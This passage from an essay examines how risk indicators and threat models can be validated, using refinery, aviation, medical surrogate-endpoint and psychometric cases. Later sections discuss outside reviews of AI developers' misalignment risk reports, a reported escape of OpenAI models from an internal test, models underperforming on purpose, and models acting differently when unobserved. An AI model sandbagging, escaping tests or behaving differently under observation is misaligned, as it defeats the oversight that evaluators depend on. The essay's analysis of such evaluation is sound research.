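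A risk indicator may not need an accurate estimate of total risk. Suppose two teams' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 because they disagree about how often the threat arises. That frequency cancels out when they calculate how much a failing valve multiplies the risk, so they can still agree on the importance of testing it. But if they disagree about whether the valve is on the path to the accident, their multipliers will differ too.

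Agreement between teams is harder to interpret than disagreement. The 2019 paper compares the risk barometer with an established method called TEC2O, which updates the expected frequency of leaks:

leak frequency = baseline frequency × technical factor × management factor

The researchers compare how widely the two methods' results vary over time and whether they lean towards high or low values. The comparison can show that one method reacts more strongly to changes or is more cautious, but not which one is right. Both methods also use weighted sums to calculate the effect of their indicators. If a worn valve matters only when an alarm has also failed, a weighted sum misses the combination, so the two methods could agree closely while making the same mistake.

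### Comparing lists of hazards

STPA produces a list of scenarios instead of a probability, so researchers test it by comparing people's lists with a reference list. Suppose the reference list has 40 risks and a participant lists 30, 24 of which match. The participant has 24 hits, 16 misses and six false alarms. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, uses both hits and false alarms, so participants can't get a good score just by listing everything they can think of.

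*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) used this approach for STPA and two other methods for analysing whole systems, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions, so the researchers could measure how well the results matched the reference and how consistently participants repeated their own analyses. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant difference between them.

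This result weakens the argument that STPA is better because it finds more scenarios than older methods, although the study did not include those methods. It also suggests that the indicators a company derives from STPA may depend heavily on who did the analysis and when.

People can disagree about the causes of an accident even when they know the outcome. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), participants used three methods for explaining accidents, including CAST, which is based on Leveson's STAMP model. Their results again agreed only moderately with an expert analysis, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. People will probably disagree at least as much about the causes of an accident that has not happened yet.

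In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found that individuals who used Net-HARMS did poorly, but that validity was high once the researchers pooled their analyses. Pooling helps because one person may notice a risk that others miss. If ten people each independently have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a risk, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them will notice it. But if none of them can imagine the risk, the chance is zero however many people take part.

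Two of the paper's three authors wrote the reference list, and other experts reviewed it. When experts examined the participants' false alarms, they found that some might be credible risks, so the list was probably incomplete. A score in these experiments measures agreement with the experts, who may have missed the same path as everyone else.

### What a peer reviewer can find

Peer review can catch some errors without accident data. A reviewer of the 787 assessment could have asked why a short circuit would stay within one cell, and would have found no engineering justification in the document. Whether anyone notices such a gap depends on the reviewer. In April 2013, after both battery failures, the American official in charge of aircraft certification still described the process as "robust".

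To make reviews more systematic, Rae and colleagues arrange the known flaws of risk assessments into levels of maturity. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws listed for the levels below. The first three levels are:

| Level | Quality of the assessment | A typical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Nobody can reconstruct how the analysts did the work | The report does not define the boundary of the system |
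| 2. Invalid | Errors in the analysis far outweigh the uncertainty it is meant to measure | The analysts ignore natural disasters |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Errors are about as large as that uncertainty | The analysts use too little data from the plant itself |

At the fourth level, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the data and the science, not from mistakes. The order of the levels is useful because serious flaws can hide others. For example, if nobody can tell which version of a design the analysts studied, a reviewer cannot check whether they described it correctly.

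Some level 2 flaws are easy to spot. One is a result that exactly meets the regulator's target, which suggests that somebody adjusted the inputs until it did. Another is the assumption that a system is safe whenever it behaves as designed, the mistake that destroyed the Mars Polar Lander.

The treatment of omissions has a loophole, however. Leaving out external events counts as this kind of flaw only if the analysts did not explicitly exclude them from the scope. The Fukushima estimates covered faults inside the plant, so they could have passed that item despite omitting the tsunami. A reviewer might have caught the problem under a separate item, on assessments that answer the wrong question because their scope is too narrow, but only if the reviewer already thought tsunamis mattered.

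Peer review also has a more basic limit, which is that a reviewer can confirm that the analysts followed good practice but cannot compare their result with the true risk. The written standards that Rae and colleagues examined all ultimately rely on expert judgement, and experts make subtle errors. Rae and colleagues cite a textbook that describes 19 fundamental misunderstandings about risk, many of which they have seen in industry. They present their own model as a hypothesis. They checked that the flaws it describes occur in real assessments, but not that assessments without those flaws make better predictions.

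Researchers who publish safety models do not seem to check them more often in some fields than in others. In *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Sadeghi and Goerlandt examined a sample of 151 articles from the journal *Safety Science* published between 2010 and 2019. They found no relationship between whether an article considered validation and its industry, country, type of model, safety concept or stage of the system's life. The five p-values were between 0.50 and 0.60, so there was no sign of a pattern, although a sample of this size could miss a modest one.

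### Testing analysts on accidents they do not know

A blind test guards against hindsight, which makes most reported successes of accident models hard to judge. The organisers choose a system that has had an accident, give its design to analysts who have not heard of the accident, and check whether their analysis includes it. If an analyst misses the accident, their model is incomplete, even if it is well documented.

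Success is harder to interpret, because an analyst who lists 500 scenarios may include the real accident without giving anyone a reason to prevent it ahead of the other 499. In a fair test, analysts would therefore rank their scenarios or submit only a limited number. The test would also need to include several accidents, because finding one could be luck. It can use only accidents that have already happened, so even a method that does well may miss a new kind of accident.

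The Electric Power Research Institute compared six ways of analysing hazards in digital control systems, including event trees, STPA and two versions of a method that examines how each part or function can fail. According to an NRC meeting record, the institute found that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several. Comparing the methods' strengths helps engineers choose which to use for a job, but it does not measure how many unknown accidents each method would find.

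Nuclear researchers have come closer to a proper prediction test for one part of the accident model, the chance that operators make a mistake. In a study described by the NRC, several teams used different methods to predict how operators would perform a fixed set of emergency actions. Real crews then performed those actions in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and an independent group compared the predictions with what the crews did. One phase covered nine actions in response to a burst tube in a steam generator. This works because researchers can repeat the emergency with each available crew. The study tests the estimates of human error, but not the choice of which emergencies to stage.

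Any dated, published accident model can also be tested blind against later accidents, because nobody could have known about them when the model was written. The 787 fault tree failed such a test within 52,000 flight hours. AI companies' threat models can be tested the same way. When OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, anyone with an earlier threat model could check whether it included that path. A threat model that left the path out was incomplete, and for one that included it, the next question is whether the company had an indicator or a safeguard for it.

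### Checks that cannot fail

Safety work can give people confidence in a system even though it could not have shown them that the system was unsafe. Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander call this "probative blindness", and it can occur even when staff work conscientiously and follow every rule. The alarm tests at Texas City were an example, because they could not reveal the defect but each pass gave people a reason to feel safer.

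The value of a review depends on how often it would approve a dangerous system. Suppose that one system in ten is unsafe and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the safe ones:

| Share of unsafe systems that reviewers approve | Chance that an approved system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 9.0% |
| 90% | 10%, the same as before the review |

The review in the last row is worthless, however much work goes into it. Organisations rarely know these approval rates for catastrophic risks, but before a review begins they can ask which findings would make them delay or change the system. If nobody can name one, the review is unlikely to affect the decision.

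This is stricter than asking whether a review produces criticism. Reviewers may request dozens of corrections even when everyone involved knows the launch date will not move. But a review that changes nothing may still have been worthwhile if it could have found a serious problem but found none.

### Outside reviews of AI developers

AI companies are only beginning to open their risk models to such checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria that SaferAI derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

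The median company scored 16 per cent on SaferAI's criteria for risk identification, which includes building threat models. A company that copied the best commitment made by any competitor on each criterion would have scored only 47 per cent.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, and SaferAI acknowledges that companies may do more or less than they write down. It also acknowledges that it checked whether commitments exist, not how good they are, and that scoring involves judgement. Several companies have since revised their policies. The scores therefore show how little the companies had committed to checking their threat models, not whether any of those models is wrong.

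METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In 2025, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim could still be true.

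The same distinction matters for Anthropic's August 2026 report, which argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

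That last doubt is close to a diagnosis of probative blindness. If Anthropic's methods would give much the same result for a more dangerous model, a reassuring result from them is weak evidence. The agreement also will not last long, because a reason based on limited abilities weakens as models become more capable.

According to its table of contents, the August report spends about two pages on Anthropic's claim that the threat modelling is sufficient, compared with nine on the claim about covert abilities. Length is a poor measure of quality, but the claim that the modelling is complete is harder to defend. The report also contains a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. Claude may well find errors in the reasoning, but it is not an independent check on an argument about whether models like it are trustworthy.

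The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the company's own account can find gaps in the argument more easily than facts the company left out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to remove any part of the review, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

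METR had much more access for its next review, published in November 2026, which examined the August report's section on automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. However, a threshold is a poor indicator if reviewers with extensive private data cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

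Most of the evidence behind this judgement is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, especially if faster progress is itself part of the risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on the missing material. But it also writes that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be especially useful.

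Reviewers can provide a second opinion by doing their own analysis instead of checking the company's. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger that AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without permission. An outside assessment can reveal paths to an accident that a company has overlooked. But with only one outside team, readers cannot see how much a second team's conclusions would differ. That comparison between teams was the most valuable result of the chemical benchmark exercises.

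In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, questions whether outsiders are ready to verify anything. Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. For example, good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants investigators to form specific hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the investigators too, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly investigator.

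## How often have plausible mechanisms misled where outcomes could be counted?

Outside reviewers can judge whether an AI company's risk report is well argued, but they have no record of catastrophes to compare its conclusions with. Medical researchers have also justified many measurements by a causal account of how a disease kills, but unlike those reviewers, they have often been able to count the deaths afterwards.

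A measurement used in this way is called a surrogate endpoint. It is a laboratory result or physical sign, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, explain that researchers use surrogates because trials that wait for deaths take years and are expensive.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

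After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats, contracting before it has had time to fill. Patients with these beats had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. The beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless a shock restores a normal one. In the 1980s doctors had three new drugs that suppressed the extra beats, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and expected them to prevent deaths.

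The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drugs for patients whose irregular beats were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms, before anyone had tested whether the drugs prolonged life. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

The trial began in 1987 and enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats with few or no symptoms. According to 2 Minute Medicine, every patient tried the drugs before the comparison started, and the investigators kept only those whose extra beats fell by 80 to 90 per cent. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already responded to treatment in everyone they compared.

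In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. The final counts, after an average of ten months, were:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) reports a 3.6-fold rise in deaths from arrhythmia, which matches the interim results, but the final counts show a rise of about 2.6-fold. A second trial, of moricizine, also ended early because of excess deaths.

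Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, repeats an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. The trial suggests a lower figure for these three drugs. An excess of 4.8 deaths per 100 patients, applied to 200,000 users, gives about 10,000 deaths, even if all the users were as vulnerable as the patients in the trial.

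### Why sound steps led to a false conclusion

Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the argument also relied on two assumptions that nobody had shown to be true: that the beats were a cause of death and not just a sign of a badly damaged heart, and that the drugs had no other important effects.

The second assumption was certainly false. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* (2024) reports that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, but were more often fatal on the drugs. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) attributes the extra deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply, which nearly every heart attack patient of the period had to some degree. The investigators could not explain the deaths when they published the final results in 1991.

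*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarises another account of what went wrong, by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who argues that the mechanism was never as widely accepted as the usual story implies. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed to have them suppressed. The FDA and the drug companies then held a conference to decide what evidence to require for approval. Its chairman, whom several companies supported, blocked discussion of the doubts, and the meeting accepted extra beats as an endpoint.

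If Holman is right, the case is weaker evidence of how often experts' causal reasoning fails, because many of the experts had not been persuaded. But it would also be a reason to worry about who chooses the causal model, because the companies that stood to gain from the surrogate helped get it accepted, and AI companies mostly write their own threat models.

### What a valid surrogate has to do

The statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions that are enough to make a surrogate valid. First, it must be correlated with the true outcome. Second, it must capture the whole effect of the treatment on that outcome. If *T* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, the second condition is

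P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

The second condition means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the estimated chance of death. Extra heartbeats met the first condition but failed the second, since patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats and died more often. A refinery's leak count would meet the second condition if two refineries with the same count always had the same risk of explosion, whatever each had done to reduce its leaks.

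Fleming and DeMets write that the first condition is usually easy to verify and the second is not. They describe four ways for a surrogate to fail:

- The surrogate is a sign of the disease but not a step on the way to the outcome. Extra beats may have been such a sign.
- The disease causes harm by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one that the surrogate measures. The surrogate then exaggerates the benefit.
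- The treatment works by a route that the surrogate does not measure. In a trial for a rare immune disorder, the drug interferon gamma cut serious infections by 70 per cent but had no detectable effect on the surrogate, the ability of patients' cells to kill bacteria.
- The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease. Across 50 trials of treatments to lower cholesterol, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and total deaths rose by 1 per cent.

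They think the last of these explanations is usually the most plausible, though they admit that they can only speculate about individual cases. It is also the hardest to guard against with a causal model of the disease, because an analyst could trace every route from high cholesterol to death and still miss a harm caused by the pill. Similarly, when the Macondo crew closed the pipe ram, they stopped the flow but probably buckled the drill pipe.

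A surrogate on the causal path to an outcome can still mislead if it measures the wrong property. In a trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35 per cent. The women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that the new bone was denser but more brittle.

### A surrogate that worked and one that did not

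Whether a surrogate works has depended less on how convincing its mechanism was than on what happened in earlier trials. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and patients who lose them develop AIDS. It would be hard to find a more natural surrogate than the CD4 count. Fleming and DeMets report on 16 large trials that measured both the count and progression to AIDS or death:

| | CD4 count improved | CD4 count did not improve |
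|---|---|---|
| Treatment slowed progression | 7 | 1 |
| Treatment did not slow progression | 6 | 2 |

Changes in CD4 count correctly predicted whether an HIV treatment would help patients in nine of 16 trials, which Fleming and DeMets compare to tossing a coin. In one trial of 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, those who took the drug zidovudine immediately kept higher CD4 counts than those who waited until they fell ill. But 95 of the early group died within about three years, compared with 76 of the others.

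Blood pressure has been a better guide to outcomes. In large trials, treatment programmes based on diuretics, which lower blood pressure, also prevented strokes and deaths. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (2024), a reporting guideline, explains that a correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients is not enough. Researchers also have to show, across many trials, that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome. The guideline's example of good practice is a trial that justified systolic blood pressure this way. Its weaker example justified pulse wave velocity only by its correlation with heart disease and death.

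So mechanism alone did not establish blood pressure as a surrogate, and it may still not be a good one for every drug that lowers it. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets considered it reliable for low-dose diuretics but warned that calcium channel blockers, a newer class of drug, might have other effects that cancelled the benefit of lower blood pressure.

### A count from cancer trials

These cases come from articles about failure, so they cannot show how common failure is. Prasad, Kim and colleagues (2015) give a better estimate in *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology*. They searched for studies that pooled randomised cancer trials and compared treatments' effects on a surrogate with their effects on survival. They found 36 articles, which reported 65 correlations.

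| Strength of the correlation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.7 or less) | 34 | 52% |
| Medium (between 0.7 and 0.85) | 16 | 25% |
| High (0.85 or more) | 15 | 23% |

A correlation of 0.7 means the surrogate accounts for about half of the variation in how much treatments prolong life. More than half of the published correlations were 0.7 or lower.

This does not mean that 52 per cent of the surrogates were invalid. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026), a simulation of cancer screening trials, found that a valid surrogate can correlate weakly with deaths and that an invalid one can have a statistically significant correlation. The evidence is also incomplete, because only five of the studies tried to include unpublished trials, and those five obtained about half of the eligible ones.

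Many surrogates have never had such a test. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* (2016) examined 55 FDA approvals of cancer drugs on the basis of surrogates and found no formal analysis of the surrogate's link to survival for 25 of them. The ASCO Post's *Few Oncology Drugs Approved on Surrogate Endpoints Currently Have Evidence of Survival* reports that, of the drugs approved this way between 2008 and 2012, 14 per cent had turned out to prolong life by August 2015, 50 per cent had not, and the effect of the other 36 per cent on survival was still unknown.

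### Does a causal claim need both kinds of evidence?

Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much weight a mechanism deserves. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim normally requires both a correlation between cause and effect and a mechanism that explains it. Williamson's *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019) clarifies that researchers must show that some mechanism exists but need not know its details.

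One argument for requiring a mechanism is that a correlation can have many other explanations, including chance, bias and a shared cause. Two large studies found that the heaviest users of mobile phones had more of certain cancers, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer considered the evidence for a mechanism weak and judged chance or bias the most likely explanation. Requiring a correlation helps rule out plausible mechanisms that have no net effect, as happened with the heart drugs.

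Howick rejects the double requirement. Doctors rightly used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain. It is also hard to identify mechanisms in the body and to predict how they behave under treatment. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

Even a plausible mechanism and a correlation together can mislead. Oestrogen lowers fats in the blood, so doctors expected hormone replacement therapy to protect older women's hearts, and studies comparing users with non-users found less heart disease among users. A large randomised trial later found more harm than benefit, at least for women over 60. In one of the earlier studies, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones cannot prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Williamson could reply that the earlier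 studies had observed a correlation without establishing one, because they had not ruled out such differences. That is a fair defence of the thesis, but it would have been little help to doctors at the time, who had no easy way to tell an observed correlation from an established one.

Howick still allows a mechanism to justify a treatment by itself under two conditions. Researchers must have identified the links between treatment and outcome and established how those links behave under treatment. Their reasoning must also explicitly account for the links' complexity and uncertainty. Radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swelling in the neck that presses on the windpipe, meets both conditions. It shrinks the goitre, which widens the windpipe and lets more air through, so patients should breathe more easily. A trial later confirmed that they do.

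The goitre argument is short and mostly mechanical, and clinical studies had already shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Few threat models are nearly as simple or as well supported. A mechanistic justification for a test of dangerous AI capabilities would fail Howick's conditions because it is incomplete, and Russo and Williamson's because it lacks a correlation.

Williamson distinguishes establishing a claim from acting on it as a precaution, which can be reasonable when the action has few downsides or inaction could do serious harm. This supports treating a high test score as a warning, but it doesn't support a company treating a low score as permission to release a model, because the precaution then would be to wait.

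### From patients to catastrophes

The heart drug trial discredited the inference that suppressing extra beats would remove the danger. The beats were still a valid warning sign, since patients who had them were in more danger. Most risk indicators have the same problem once someone acts on them. A model's score on a hacking test may be a reasonable warning, but if the developer trains the model until the score falls, the lower score is weaker evidence of lower risk. The training may have changed how the model answers test questions without much changing how useful it is to an attacker.

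The 52 per cent figure should not be applied to refineries, because cancer surrogates have to predict how much longer patients live, while a refinery manager may need to know only whether the risk is rising. Engineers also designed the refinery and have its drawings, so they start with a better understanding of its mechanisms than doctors have of the body's. AI developers have less of this advantage, since nobody designed the inner workings of their models part by part.

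Above all, medical researchers can find their mistakes, though it took a placebo group to reveal the harm from flecainide. Doctors expected some heart attack patients to die, and a doctor with 20 patients on the drug would have seen one or two deaths in ten months, which would hardly have seemed suspicious. A trial with fewer than 1,500 patients was enough to show the harm because deaths were common, with 26 in the placebo group alone. If the outcome were an explosion with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year at each site, investigators would have to watch 1,000 sites for 260 years to expect 26 explosions.

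## Does a causal model solve the validation problem or only move it?

Doctors ran a trial, counted the deaths, and learned that suppressing extra heartbeats could kill patients. Nobody can run such a trial for refinery explosions or AI-assisted attacks on a water supply, so people who defend indicators for those harms rely on causal models that outcome counts are unlikely to confirm. Sceptics reply that a causal model only moves the validation problem from the indicator to the model. Defenders can best respond by conceding this and arguing that the model is easier to validate than the indicator.

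### The relocation argument

A refinery manager who cannot show that leaks predict explosions may argue instead from the steps that lead from one to the other. This replaces one unproved claim with several, each of which could be wrong.

Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long argument. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, took about 30 steps to conclude that the machine had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, calculate that an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would leave a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument, which is more than a million times the risk the analysis reported.

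Testing the links in a causal model also doesn't show whether the model includes every route to an accident. A vapour cloud will ignite in an experiment whether or not the refinery has a second route to an explosion, so repeating the experiment gives no evidence about whether one exists.

When there is no data for a link in the causal model, analysts ask experts to estimate it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes expert estimates as essential for new kinds of risk but difficult to validate from outside. An expert who estimates how much a benchmark score raises the chance of an attack is guessing the relationship that outcome validation would have measured.

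The US Navy takes a similar view of such estimates. Its SUBSAFE programme certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. According to Touzet and colleagues, its engineers use fault trees and event trees to work out how a submarine might be lost, but they may not use the resulting probabilities for certification, because nobody can verify them. They must produce "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that someone can check, such as the hull's demonstrated strength at a given pressure. The engineers use the causal model to decide what to test, but not as evidence for certification.

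This works well for a hull, which engineers can test under pressure. For new technology without a record of such evidence, submarine engineers also use estimates. Touzet and colleagues cite an analysis that estimated the likelihood of fires from new lithium-ion batteries. So engineers use estimates for the kind of hazard where a sceptic would trust estimates least.

### The case for moving the problem

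Outcome validation also leads to a regress, because the outcome measure itself needs validating. Researchers validated construction firms' safety practices against injury rates, then found that injury rates were mostly noise and had no discernible link to deaths. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the "infinite frustration" of relating every criterion to some more ultimate standard. Anyone who rejects causal models because their premises need further support would have to reject outcome validation for the same reason.

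The defender's main argument is that data on links accumulate much faster than data on catastrophes. Suppose three barriers stand between a threat and a catastrophe, and an engineer wants to show that all three fail together less than once in a million times the threat arises. Showing this directly, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 3 million trials without a catastrophe. If the barriers fail independently, the engineer only needs to show that each fails less than one time in 100, which takes about 300 trials per barrier without a failure, or 900 in all.

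People can also discover that a causal link is wrong while there is still time to act. Boeing's estimate for the 787's batteries proved wrong within the first 52,000 flight hours, and far fewer novices finished the laboratory trial than forecasters had predicted. Nobody could have refuted a claimed correlation between test scores and AI-caused epidemics in that time. A failed link also shows engineers roughly where to look for the fault, whereas a weak correlation gives them little idea what to repair.

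The defender can also partly answer the objection about completeness. Experiments on a known link do not reveal other paths, but watching a system in operation sometimes does. A dropped light bulb at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant began what was arguably a new class of accident, and the regulator learned of it from an incident that did not damage the core. The sceptic can still reply that finding one missing path is no evidence that it was the last.

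### Two theories of validity

Part of this dispute is about what "valid" means, which psychologists have argued about for decades. They often want to measure a trait, such as a tendency to anxiety, but have no outcome to check the test against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed validating the test together with a theory, which they called a nomological network. This is an interlocking system of laws that connects an unobserved trait to other traits and to things people can observe.

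"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring either anxiety or academic ambition. But it also correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.55 with how badly they think after painful electric shocks, while it does not correlate with their career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety accounts for all of these results.

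A developer could defend a hacking benchmark in the same way. If the benchmark measures hacking ability, models with higher scores should find more flaws in real software and give novices more help in trials, and rewording the exercises should not change the scores much. Researchers can test these predictions without waiting for a catastrophe, so Cronbach and Meehl's theory supports this defense.

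Cronbach and Meehl set strict terms for validating a test through a theoretical network. The network must make contact with observations, its steps must be explicit and public, and nobody may keep defending a test after repeated negative results. They complain that many psychologists had offered a web of plausible reasons instead, and object that "rationalization is not construct validation". A threat model that has produced no predictions would not count as validation under these terms, however plausible its steps.

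Negative results are hard to interpret because any step in the causal chain may be at fault. For example, one model outscored virologists on a test but gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. The questions may have measured the wrong ability, the novices may have lacked something other than knowledge, or the trial may have been too small. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers revise whichever part they trust least, but the revised theory must then be tested on new data. Cronbach and Meehl see no justification for basing "terminal decisions" on a test before the evidence is available. Publishing a model's files would be such a decision because nobody can undo it.

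Cronbach and Meehl also discuss how far success in one area supports claims in another. The Strong Vocational Interest Blank is a questionnaire that compares a young person's interests with those of people already happy in various occupations. Students with high engineering scores were mostly working as engineers 19 years later. They think this gives only slight support to the questionnaire's scores for other careers, but if 30 scores had all passed such a test, it would be unreasonable to give the thirty-first no credit. By the same reasoning, a company whose threat models had correctly predicted many kinds of common cybercrime would have some reason to trust its model of an attack on a power grid, though one correct prediction about phishing would not be enough.

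An indicator can become more trustworthy than the standard first used to check it. People once judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and fitted a theory of heat, so people now trust a thermometer over their hand. The American nuclear regulator's comparison of its indicators with senior managers' opinions could be a reasonable start of this kind, but it lacks the later stage, in which the indicators reveal regularities that the managers had missed.

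Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offer a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score rather than how it relates to other attributes.

By this definition, a refinery's leak count can be valid even if leaks never cause explosions. Leaks exist, and an extra leak adds an entry to the log, provided that staff report it. Whether an indicator measures a step is a separate question from whether that step leads to harm, though "valid" is often used for both. Borsboom and colleagues address only the first. A sceptic who accepts their definition therefore cannot call a leak count an invalid measure of leaks just because nobody has correlated it with explosions. However, the definition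 does not show that fewer leaks mean less danger.

The measurement question is harder for capability tests. An AI model's score can change when its ability does not, and if the model underperforms on purpose, the score depends partly on its aims.

### The extrapolator's circle

Even when a causal link passes every test, the results directly support it only under the conditions tested. For example, if a laboratory trial uses undergraduates and the threat model is about terrorists, an analyst must know that the mechanism works in much the same way in both groups before applying the result. But an analyst who knew that much about terrorists might not need the trial.

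The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* argues that several econometric methods have this problem, because they require so much information about the new population that economists could work out the effect from that information alone. Khosrowi (2021) builds on the circle to set out what any successful extrapolation strategy must avoid.

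*Models and mechanisms*, which deals with applying the results of animal experiments to people, sets two requirements for a solution. The solution must justify extending a result from one case to another even though the two differ in ways that affect the outcome, and it must work with limited information about the new case. The paper proposes comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the mechanism in the case they can study, then compare it with the new case at the stages where the two are most likely to differ.

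Engineers can often apply a causal model tested elsewhere to a refinery. Vapour burns by the same laws on a test range as it does between storage tanks, so they need to compare only a few things, such as the wind and the layout of the site. They can learn these without waiting for an explosion, so they don't need outcome data from the refinery to show that the model applies there.

Process tracing works less well for attackers, who may differ from volunteers at almost every stage in skill, patience, money and willingness to break rules. *Extrapolation of causal effects* argues that process tracing probably won't help much in economics either. Economists usually want to predict the effect of a policy that nobody has yet tried in the new population, and their preferred kinds of evidence do not reveal enough about the mechanism. A threat model is also a prediction about something that has not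 happened yet.

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book on extrapolation, Trott suggests that many problems in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation. For example, an evaluator sees a model behave well in a test and wants to conclude that it will behave well in use. This conclusion is justified only if the model behaves the same way when it believes that nobody is testing it. To establish that, the evaluator would already have to know how it behaves then, which is what the test was supposed to show. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but they then have to establish that the model was fooled.

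### The chance that the argument is wrong

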